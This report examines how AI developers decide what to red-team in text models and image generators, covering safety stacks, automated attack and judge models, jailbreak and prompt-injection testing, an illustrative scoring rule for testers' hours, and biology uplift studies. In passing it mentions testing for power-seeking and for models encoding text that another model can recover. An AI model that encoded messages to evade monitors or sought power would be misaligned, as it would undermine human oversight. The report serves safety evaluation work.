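# Choosing what to red-team in text models and in image generators

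## What red teaming is and why its scope must be chosen

AI developers use the term "red teaming" for structured adversarial testing meant to find harmful outputs or behaviour in an AI system. A tester acts as someone who wants to misuse the system, or as a user whose situation the developer did not foresee, then sends requests and records the results. The developer can then add safeguards, retrain the model or hold back a feature before the public encounters the same failure. Developers red-team both text models and image generators. Text models mainly output language or code, even if they also accept images. Image generators produce or edit pictures in response to text, uploaded images or both. Developers publish some of their findings in system cards, which are their own accounts of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

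People in the field define red teaming differently. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as people or AI exploring a new system's potential risks in a structured way. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also includes the data, infrastructure and applications around a model. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described simulating attacks to find technical risks, while employees of technology companies described a more interpretive job of judging a system's responses and the human factors around them. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a model was red-teamed unless the developer also says what the testers were looking for.

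A harm domain is one kind of harm that testers treat as a unit, such as biological weapons or sexual images of real people. A threat model describes who might cause what harm, to whom, and by what use of the system. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, frame this as a question about each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" One harm domain can include several threat models. For example, a man might use a phone app to forge a sexual image of a former partner, or a stranger might use a programming interface to forge such images of celebrities in bulk. Testing for the first threat requires photographs of private people and the ordinary consumer app, while testing for the second requires famous faces and a high volume of requests.

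Red teaming is older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it from the armed forces through cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a realistic attacker. OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments for its early text model GPT-3 and for Codex, which writes code, but Ahmad and colleagues date the company's external red teaming to an image generator, DALL-E 2, in 2022. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the text model GPT-4, and it later ran similar exercises for DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1. Google DeepMind researchers showed the same year that one language model could write test questions for another. After GPT-4, OpenAI set up a standing network of outside testers, and in 2023 a US executive order officially defined AI red teaming. The systems under test also changed. DALL-E 3 generated new images from text prompts, while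 the generator described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) could also transform existing images.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained algorithm that turns an input into a prediction, a paragraph or a picture. A system is what a person uses, and it combines one or more models with data inputs, software, hardware and an interface. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the image generator as a component of ChatGPT, the company's chat assistant. A language model wrote the request that went to DALL·E 3, and OpenAI tested whether that model refused or sufficiently rewrote prompts that broke OpenAI's policies. A tester with access to the image generator alone would have missed this defence.

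Microsoft tested both the model and the application when it prepared Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 of the company's specialists in law, policy, security, engineering and other fields first probed the raw model, without any Microsoft safeguards, to find as many kinds of failure as they could. More than 50 then tested the application with its safeguards in place, in weekly sprints on priority features and risks. They started from the first round's list of risks and found others that it had missed, which changed the order of later work. This is Microsoft's own account, and it doesn't include a count of the new risks.

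Critics think developers still spend too much of their effort on the model. Majumdar and colleagues object that current testing overlooks harms caused by interactions between models, users and environments, and they propose separate programmes for the whole system and for the model inside it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) raises the more practical objection that a team studying only the model can miss easier ways for an attacker to reach the same goal, such as through a connected tool or an upload feature.

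Testing a model early, without safeguards, is still useful. Ahmad and colleagues point out that it shows developers the base level of risk and leaves room for open-ended discovery. But a finding may be obsolete by the time the system is finished.

### The path of a request

Most commercial systems have a safety stack, a set of checks around the model that refuse requests or block inputs and outputs. What a tester can probe depends on where those checks are.

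Suppose a user asks a text assistant for help breaking into a company's network. Much of the checking of that request happens inside the model, because developers train models to refuse. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an adjustable boundary for refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful applications) when the company has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. If the model does not refuse, it generates an answer or, if it has tools, begins to act, for instance by browsing or operating a computer. Monitoring runs during tool use, and OpenAI says it can stop activity that may be unauthorised.

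According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's text models have additional safeguards for biological risks. They have live blocking, and automated systems and human reviewers also check conversations offline for signs of misuse. OpenAI suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern of misuse.

A tester can test any of these points. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October card for two text assistants, includes single challenging prompts, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) in one message or over several turns, images as input, and users under 18. It also includes prompt injection, in which hostile instructions sit inside a web page or document that the model reads on the user's behalf. In that case the user may be innocent, and the tester has to play the third party who planted the instructions.

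An image request passes through more distinct gates. Take a user who uploads a photograph of a neighbour and asks for a realistic picture of him under arrest. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, which dates from September 2026, the request goes through these steps:

1. Before the image generator receives anything, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it.
2. A separate monitor, a safety model that handles both text and images, checks everything that goes into the generator. Since the user has uploaded a photograph, the system also analyses the photograph and the instruction together.
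3. The image generator produces the picture.
4. The monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it and blocks it if it breaks policy.

The second step analyses the image and the request together because a photograph of a neighbour and a request for an arrest scene are each harmless alone, but combined they make a false record about a real person. OpenAI's outline of the stack for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, listed a text check, an input-image check and an output check. The outline for version 2.5 adds the combined check for malicious edits.

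A tester of this system can vary the wording, the uploaded picture, the combination of the two, or the kind of finished image that the output check has to recognise. OpenAI ran an automated test of the whole system and sorted the adversarial prompts by whether they led to a safe picture, a blocked one, or a prohibited one that would have reached the user. A small share fell into the last group. An end-to-end test like this measures what matters to the public, but engineers also have to test each layer separately to find out which check failed.

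### Who tests, and with what

In manual testing, people write the requests and judge the answers. They notice failures that nobody had listed in advance. For example, red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that results vary with the tester's creativity, which could leave critical gaps in the assessment of a model.

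Automated testing usually involves an attack model, a target model and a judge model, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls them. A human tester sets the objective, the attack model writes inputs to achieve it, the target model responds, and the judge model evaluates the responses. In a 2022 Google DeepMind experiment of this kind, one language model wrote questions for a dialogue version of the company's Gopher model, and a scoring model picked out the questions that led to harmful answers. The researchers generated about 500,000 questions to search for offensive replies, and the machine-written questions drew out such replies at least as well as human-written ones from earlier work.

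No team of people could write attacks at that scale. But OpenAI reports that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce varied new attacks that fail. Its researchers tried to correct this by rewarding an attack model for both succeeding and differing from its past attempts. The automated judge can also be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges in its Images 2.5 card that automated policy labels may contain errors.

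In practice, developers combine open-ended human testing with automated testing. When outside testers explored DALL-E 3 without a fixed agenda, they found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm imagery. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to expand their prompts into a larger test set for selected topics. The subjects of the automated test therefore depended on what the human testers had happened to find.

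Testers may work for the developer or come from outside. An internal team sees the model first and can work where intellectual property or legal limits make outside access impractical, but the company is then assessing its own model. External testers reduce that conflict of interest, real or perceived, and bring knowledge a developer may lack. For example, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external campaigns take a great deal of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have.

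External testers are not always independent. In OpenAI's campaigns, the company selects the testers, decides which version they see and writes their instructions. A few tests are run entirely by outsiders. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested seven models from several companies under one protocol covering language, combined vision and language, and image generation, and found that safety differed sharply among them.

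### Why scope is a choice

None of these methods, alone or together, covers everything a system might do, partly because expert time is limited. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts on biological risks alone. Ahmad and colleagues list 16 examples of areas that a campaign might test, from cybersecurity and medicine to persuasion. At Anthropic's rate for biology, testing them all would take about 2,400 hours of specialists' time. The true figure would be lower because some areas need less expertise than biological weapons, but developers release new versions every few months and would have to repeat much of the testing. The work can also harm testers psychologically, because they have to think like attackers and handle harmful material.

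The number of possible requests has no upper bound. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports that people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's image tools. A large test of 100,000 prompts would equal about 15 seconds of that traffic. Products also change while they are being tested. Version 2.6 introduced animated images, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a new system card for it. The company had already cautioned that its findings for version 2.5 applied to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the specific models and safeguards tested.

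The most important limit for planning is that red teaming finds only the kinds of problems people test for. One participant in the *Organization Matters* interviews oversaw a system that writes automatic comments under posts on a large social media platform. The team worked from a predetermined list of keywords, which shaped and limited the harms it assessed. A comment can be cruel without containing any word on such a list. Much more sophisticated work has the same limit. For GPT-5.5, a text model, OpenAI ran targeted red teaming on advanced cybersecurity and biology, alongside a wider suite of safety evaluations and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. If the targeted tests found no problems, that would be reassuring about those two subjects, but it would not be evidence of how the model responds to a suicidal teenager, for example. Even the broad exercise on GPT-4, with 41 outside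 specialists in fields from nuclear risk to education, was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks", according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Developers therefore have to decide in advance where to spend their testers' hours. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends writing down a specific threat model, keeping to it, and basing the picture of the attacker on frequently updated threat intelligence and records of how people use the system. Some of the time still has to stay open-ended, because following a threat model too strictly would rule out accidental discoveries like the one that exposed GPT-4o's voice imitation. Ahmad and colleagues describe a division of labour that allows for both. Internal teams usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do, and outside testers then refine or widen the list. OpenAI's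 priorities differed between GPT-4 and DALL-E 3.

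## How developers choose which harms to test

For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, autonomous capabilities (the ability to act without supervision) and power-seeking behaviour (a tendency to gain resources or influence). Ahmad and colleagues write that for DALL-E 3 the "more salient experiences" concerned misinformation in images and bias in how they represent people. They give these examples to explain whom OpenAI recruited, so the lists mainly show what expertise the company wanted on each team, and neither is a full ranking of harms. A chemist can tell whether GPT-4's description of a reaction is correct, but has no particular advantage in recognising a fake news photograph.

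### OpenAI's process

In OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns, staff first decide which harm domains matter most and which threat models testers should consider, then recruit testers to match.

Ahmad and colleagues name four sources of information for the ranking. Early evaluations show where a new model may be more capable than its predecessor. If it answers biology questions much better, for example, biology moves up the list. Past problems with content policy show where earlier systems failed. Developers also consider expected uses, since a model for writing software needs different tests from one for making birthday cards. The fourth source is "relevant contextual considerations", which Ahmad and colleagues don't define. An election soon after the launch would be an example.

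According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI chose which areas to red-team in GPT-4 partly because it had already seen risks there in language models and other AI systems, and partly because users were becoming more interested in using language models in those areas. It started with a hypothesis about which areas carried the highest risk, tested those, and adjusted the list as results came in.

The inputs can conflict. Suppose early evaluations show a jump in a model's knowledge of chemistry, while most expected users are schoolchildren who want help with essays. The evaluations are a reason to hire chemists, and the expected users are a reason to hire child safety specialists. Ahmad and colleagues do not explain how to weigh the two.

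They recommend giving each domain a hypothesis that answers their guiding question of what the risk is, to whom, and "posed by whom or what". In cybersecurity, one hypothesis could be that a criminal with little technical skill uses the model to write convincing fraudulent emails to office workers, and another that a skilled attacker uses it to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software. A fraud specialist could test the first, but the second calls for a software security researcher. The hypothesis also gives the team a reason for each test and something to compare the results with.

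The question ends with "or what" because some harms involve no malicious person. The white paper's appendix includes questions about whether a model has become over-confident or invents more citations in law and medicine. A lawyer who unknowingly cites a case the model invented has not misused the system, but the client may lose in court as a result.

For the sciences and cybersecurity, the appendix's criterion is whether a model meaningfully changes the speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or expertise involved in causing harm. People in the field call this uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with other available means. A model that repeats a textbook passage about a pathogen may look alarming in a transcript but provide no uplift, because an attacker could get the same information from the textbook. Developers therefore have to recruit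 testers who can compare a model's output with what a search engine or library already offers.

Letting internal staff make the first ranking can leave gaps, because OpenAI recruits outside experts according to that ranking. If the company has put biology and cybersecurity first, most of the people it invites to revise the list will be biologists and security researchers. They can correct the company's view of biology, but they are less likely to notice that nobody is testing for forged sexual images. OpenAI partly guarded against this in 2023, when it called for members of its standing network of testers. It listed 26 fields of interest, from physics to anthropology, and said it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. But OpenAI still chose the members for each project, and a member could contribute as few as five to ten hours a year.

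Developers also have to decide whether to test a domain with people or with an established benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the decision depends on how mature the existing evaluations are and how much confidence developers have in them. They consider human testing particularly valuable for new forms of interaction, such as the feature OpenAI added to DALL-E in 2022 for replacing part of a picture. Developers may not yet have enough experience with such a feature to know what a good benchmark would measure.

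When a domain has a good benchmark, a developer can run it on each new version of a model and move human testers to other domains. The benchmarked domain still needs some human testing. Ahmad and colleagues expect more capable models to need more knowledgeable testers, because fewer people will be able to judge how dangerous an expert-level answer is.

The list of domains can change again after testing. OpenAI's staff compare each finding with its existing policies, and if no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. For example, testers found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text. OpenAI then paid for further evaluations of whether one model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

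The instructions given to testers also narrow the scope. For exploratory work, OpenAI often lets testers try whatever they like, while more structured campaigns may specify both the domains and the threat models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how the wording of such instructions frames the testing. It includes an exercise from KAIST, a South Korean university, whose organisers asked testers to look for stereotypes about *jibangdae*, universities outside the Seoul area. A tester who follows that instruction will spend the session looking for one prejudice rather than other faults the model might have.

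### What OpenAI's list of areas leaves out

The 16 testing areas in the white paper's appendix range from software and elections to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. None covers sexual imagery or pictures of real people.

The closest areas in the appendix would be a poor fit for fake nude images of real people. The privacy area covers whether a model can reveal private information, and the violence and self-harm area covers whether it refuses to give answers that support either. If a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph and asks for a version in which she is naked, the picture contains no private fact about her, since the generator invented the body, and it does not promote violence or self-harm. A team that worked down the list could finish without trying this request.

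OpenAI knew about such harms when it published the list. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found a weakness in the DALL-E systems' defences against sexually explicit images, and that OpenAI corrected it before release. The 2023 call for testers had included child safety, biometrics (the measurement of faces and other bodily features) and misinformation, none of which has its own area in the appendix. Ahmad and colleagues also describe the list as illustrative and expect testers to help shape its questions. So the absence of sexual images from the list is not evidence that OpenAI doesn't test for them.

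More likely, OpenAI drew up the list mainly with text models in mind. Many of its questions concern things only a text model does, such as writing programs, citing sources and making arguments. This matters most to smaller companies that borrow a published list because they can't afford to develop their own. A company that used OpenAI's list for an image app would have to add some of the most important domains itself.

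The DALL-E 3 campaign similarly shows the risk of relying on the company's own priorities. If OpenAI had restricted its testers to its two stated concerns, misinformation and representation, they might not have reported the gaps in the system's handling of sexual content and self-harm imagery before launch.

### How other organisations set scope

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), development teams identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks for the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. They identified a broader range of risks for MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose text model, because people can use it for many kinds of writing and reasoning.

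Microsoft's three image risks do not overlap with the two concerns that Ahmad and colleagues mention for DALL-E 3. The difference may be partly due to purpose, since OpenAI was explaining whom it recruited and Microsoft was identifying risks to measure and reduce. The models are also more than two years apart. Treating either list as the standard set of harms for image generators would be unwise, because even the two combined cover only five subjects and omit self-harm.

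Microsoft also has to choose which products to examine most closely. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and the answers determine which requirements apply. A separate review covers what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft carried out more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026.

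Over the same year the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Its central AI Red Team, which concentrates on new, high-impact technologies and risks, ran just over 100 operations in 2025. The periods differ and one operation might cover several features, but the team probably didn't test most of them. Product groups do their own baseline evaluations, so those features may still have been tested. But for most features, the answers to a few questions at the start may have influenced the testing more than any red teamer did.

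Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends that teams building applications on language models start without a list of harms. Testers first explore the system and record anything problematic. The team then writes a list of harms, with definitions and examples, for testers to use in later rounds. In those rounds, testers concentrate on the most severe harms and the contexts where they are likely to occur, and add new harms to the list as they find them.

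OpenAI usually sets its priorities before the outside testers arrive. Microsoft has testers explore before it sets priorities, which reduces the risk that the first list will reflect only what the staff already believe. But exploration by generalists can't reveal much about a domain such as virology, where testers need years of training to recognise a dangerous answer. Microsoft therefore assigns specialists to particular harms. It also suggests recruiting ordinary users who had no part in developing the product, and considering switching assignments between rounds so that more than one person looks at each harm.

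Anthropic began with a specific threat when it tested for national security risks in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company and outside specialists first defined the threat models that advances in AI could make worse. They then identified the barriers that currently stop people from doing the harm, and devised diagnostic tasks to test whether a model could help someone overcome them. The specialists probed the model at length only after these steps.

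Anthropic prepared in such detail because one worrying answer can't cause a biological attack. An attacker would need precise and reliable help with many tasks in succession. But a single sexual image of a real person can be enough to harm that person. A developer can therefore plan its tests for such images around single outputs, while a biology campaign has to examine whole sequences of work. Examining sequences takes many more expert hours, which limits how many domains a fixed budget can cover.

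In Google DeepMind's 2022 experiment on its Gopher model, the researchers searched for offensive content, leaked data, inappropriate use of contact details, and bias against groups. They relied on an automated scoring model, and a team that does this can look only for harms the model can detect, so the available technology partly determines the scope. A program can label an offensive reply fairly easily, but judging whether a long conversation had made a lonely user more dependent on a chatbot would be much harder to automate. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind accounts describe early exercises, and both companies' current practice may differ.

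The 2023 US executive order on AI asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidelines for red teaming. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Microsoft has organised its own programme around them. Its staff choose the scope during mapping, when they establish what a technology does and list the risks that apply to it. Red teaming and other tests come next, as part of measuring. This gives developers an order of work, but they still have to decide whether nudity or misinformation deserves more of their testers' time.

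*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", and provides a bank of questions to guide future exercises. These questions can remind a team of something it has overlooked, but the team still has to decide how many hours to give each subject.

### A simple scoring rule

Neither OpenAI's white paper nor Microsoft's planning guide includes a formula for dividing testers' hours. The rule below was made up for this report as an illustration, and no developer has endorsed it. It is meant to expose the judgements behind a testing plan so that people can argue about them.

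A team gives each harm domain three scores. Exposure, from 1 to 5, is how often people are likely to seek or encounter the harm in this system. Severity, from 1 to 5, is how bad the result would be. Uncertainty, from 1 to 3, is how little the team knows about the system's behaviour in that domain. A domain with a reliable, recent benchmark would score 1 for uncertainty, while a new capability that nobody has examined would score 3. The team multiplies the scores:

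weight = exposure × severity × uncertainty

It then shares out the hours in proportion:

hours for a domain = total hours × (weight of the domain ÷ sum of all the weights)

Suppose a team has 120 hours and only two domains to consider, biology and sexual content about real people. It might score a text assistant and an image generator as follows.

| System | Harm domain | Exposure | Severity | Uncertainty | Weight | Hours |
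|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text assistant | Biology | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 100 |
| Text assistant | Sexual content about real people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Image generator | Biology | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Image generator | Sexual content about real people | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

Biology accounts for 30 of the text assistant's total weight of 36. Few users will ask for help with a pathogen, but the possible harm is extreme and the team doesn't yet know how capable the new model is. More users will ask for sexual stories about real people, but the team has scored these as less severe than a realistic picture, and its existing tests show how the assistant responds.

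The team reverses the hours for the image generator. Many people may try to make sexual pictures of someone they know, and a realistic fake can do lasting damage. Biology keeps its severity score of 5, but the team expects few attempts because a picture helps an attacker less than pages of instructions.

### Weaknesses of the rule

Every score is a judgement, so the arithmetic is less exact than it looks. If a colleague scores exposure to biological misuse of the text assistant as 1 instead of 2, biology drops from 100 hours to about 86. If the same colleague also raises the uncertainty about sexual content from 1 to 2, biology drops to about 67, so two one-point disagreements have moved a third of the specialists' time. Changes at the bottom of a scale have the largest effect, because going from 1 to 2 doubles a weight, while going from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter.

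Better evidence can settle some of these disagreements, especially about exposure. Microsoft analysed aggregated usage records from its Copilot assistant and found that health questions dominated use on mobile phones. Nearly one in five health conversations involved someone assessing their own symptoms. A planner who had imagined Copilot mainly as an office tool would probably have scored medical advice too low. A new product has no such records, and red-team findings are a poor substitute because ten successful attempts by a skilled tester may reflect only the tester's persistence. Microsoft warns in its planning guide against using specific examples from red teaming to measure how widespread a harm is.

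The results also depend on how the team divides harms into domains. Forging a sexual image of a former partner and forging one of a celebrity are different threat models, so a team could reasonably score them separately. If each scored 50 for the image generator, biology's share of the 120 hours would fall from 20 to about 11, even though the generator and its users were the same. A manager could therefore get more time for a subject by splitting it in two.

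Multiplying the scores can also give rare catastrophes too little weight. Severity runs only from 1 to 5, so the worst possible outcome counts as five times as bad as the mildest, though an attack that killed thousands of people would be far more than five times as bad as a rude cartoon. If mildly offensive pictures score 5 for exposure, 1 for severity and 2 for uncertainty, their weight is 10, the same as that of biology in the image generator, and the two would get equal time. The scale also has no score above 5 to separate the death of many people from grave harm to one, so biological attacks and forged sexual images both score 5 in the example.

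A wider scale would reduce the problem, but it would require estimates nobody can make with confidence. If severity ran to 1,000,000, a team's guess about whether a biological attack rated 100,000 or the full million would determine almost the entire budget.

Some domains also need more hours of testing than others. Anthropic's 2023 work with biosecurity experts took more time than the whole budget in the example, so a team with 20 hours couldn't repeat it. The team could answer a narrower question, such as whether an image generator can draw technically accurate laboratory diagrams. If 20 hours is too little to answer any question usefully, the team would do better to ask for more time than to start testing.

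The rule can rank only harms that somebody has already thought of. Nobody could have scored GPT-4o's unintended imitation of users' voices before a tester noticed it. Adding domains to the list helps, but a long list can also make a team overconfident about its coverage.

### Minimums and time for exploration

Planners can fix the rule by guaranteeing catastrophic domains a minimum number of testing hours, whatever the formula gives them, and by reserving some time for testers to explore without a list.

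For the image generator, a team might set aside 24 of its 120 hours for open exploration and set a minimum of 30 for biology. The formula would divide the remaining 96 hours into 16 for biology and 80 for sexual content. Since 16 is below the minimum, the team would raise biology to 30 and leave 66 for sexual content. A full budget would cover many more domains, and the scores would change with the product.

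The minimum number of hours guaranteed to a domain should depend on what the team needs to find out. The team can use Anthropic's method to estimate it. They identify the barriers an attacker would face, write a diagnostic task for each important barrier, and work out how long specialists need to complete the tasks and judge the results. The team can also begin with a short screening test. If the image generator can't produce a legible diagram, the team can move most of the guaranteed hours to other domains and repeat the screening on the next version.

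Minimums only work if few domains qualify for them. Six domains with 20 guaranteed hours each would use up all 120, leaving none for the formula to divide. Microsoft's criteria for Sensitive Uses would be too broad, because many of the harms that a red team studies can cause significant physical or psychological injury. The company's Frontier Governance Framework has a narrower test, covering advanced capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or that could endanger public safety on a large scale. Biological weapons would meet that standard and forged sexual images of one person would not, although the formula can still give the images most of the hours.

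Open exploration is harder to justify funding because no one can promise what it will find. Its results also depend heavily on who does it. A team of security engineers may explore for 24 hours and find only security problems, so the reserved time is a good opportunity to include the ordinary users and varied specialists that Microsoft recommends. It also makes sense to save some of that time until the product is nearly finished. Bing Chat's testers were still finding new risks after they had a list from the raw model, and a team that had used all its exploratory hours in the first round would have had no time to investigate them.

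## What text models are tested for first

A written answer usually causes harm only when a person acts on it or when software connected to the model carries it out. For example, instructions for growing a pathogen are harmful only if someone with a laboratory follows them, and a wrong dose of medicine only if a patient takes it. Testers of text models therefore concentrate on what could happen after the reply. They ask how much the model would increase a malicious person's ability to do harm, whether its answers are accurate, and what it can do on its own with tools such as a web browser.

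Whether a false answer does harm depends on the question. A false answer about drug interactions endangers the person who asked, but one about making a nerve agent would probably protect the public. It usually takes an expert to notice either error.

Some text, such as a message encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts, does harm as soon as someone reads it. Developers test for this too, but they usually treat it separately from the risks they consider catastrophic.

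### How the newest system cards divide the testing

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released text models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Each company separates a short list of severe risks from everything else it tests for.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Its list of severe risks comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability, including High and Critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 follows the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out a list from Google's own framework. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google assesses content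 safety separately from advanced capabilities. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model acts as its developer intends.

| Developer and models | Severe risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Model safety and behaviour; alignment |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Chemistry and biology; automated AI research; alignment; cybersecurity, in its own group | Breaches of usage policy; user wellbeing; bias and integrity |
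| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; harmful manipulation; exploratory work on misalignment | Content safety |

Google's row is the oldest, and the division it shows may have changed. The company published a new version of its framework in April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October.

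The companies agree on testing for risks in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. They differ on manipulation, which is on Google's list of severe risks but not among OpenAI's tracked categories for GPT-6.2. These lists come from standing policies, so much of the scope of testing for a new model is settled before anyone has tried it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Testers of chemical and biological weapons risks have to specify whom the model might help. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. A team can study CB-1 with people who have little training, but it needs accomplished scientists to study CB-2.

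Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It had already found the June model, Mythos 5, harder to judge than earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards, although the model stayed below CB-2.

Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on demanding scientific problems with the help of its November model, Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's newsletter review of the system card, quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have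 finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem. Errors like these are hard to see in a single reply, where each citation looks reasonable. Experts notice them when they try to build a complete plan and find that part of it won't work.

Opus 5.5 presumably has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic treats the model's predecessor, Opus 5, the same way, and deployed the related Sonnet 5.5 on the assumption that it had CB-1 capabilities. Mythos 5.2 saved specialists more time than Opus 5.5 in the exercise and still didn't cross the CB-2 threshold.

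Outsiders can't easily check these judgements. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have crossed it. MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision from outside and noted that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. As far as the reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026. A developer can't easily assemble teams of specialists for every new version, so it can repeat the most informative test least often.

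OpenAI has put more public emphasis on novices. In June 2025 it warned that its coming models could help people with little or no scientific training develop biological weapons (Fortune, 2025). Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most requests about biological weapons and poisons, but that some users still received step-by-step replies that a person with high-school biology could understand. Carrying out those steps in a laboratory is much harder.

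### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether text models help beginners do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so classifier refusals could not explain a poor result.

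The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Their tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

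The AI group did slightly better on other measures. It succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

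Participants' accounts suggest why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements that are hard to describe. The models were good at step-by-step cell culture but often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners couldn't spot the errors.

The clearest lesson for a team setting its priorities is that high scores on written biology tests are unreliable evidence of uplift. The same models had done very well on such tests. An expert who reads only the transcript may also overestimate the danger, because she would notice and fix a mistake that would stop a novice.

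The trial can't show that biology deserves fewer hours now. Its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived partway through and are more than a year old. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Hong and colleagues expected many more people to finish, and calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They caution against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The trial also gives no information about the specialists in Anthropic's CB-2 threat model.

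The trial is evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models would turn beginners into competent virologists within two months. But it does not rule out a moderate increase in success, and even that would matter if the outcome were an epidemic. Nobody has shown large uplift for novices in a laboratory, so the case for testing biology early rests on the severity of an attack and on uncertainty about current models.

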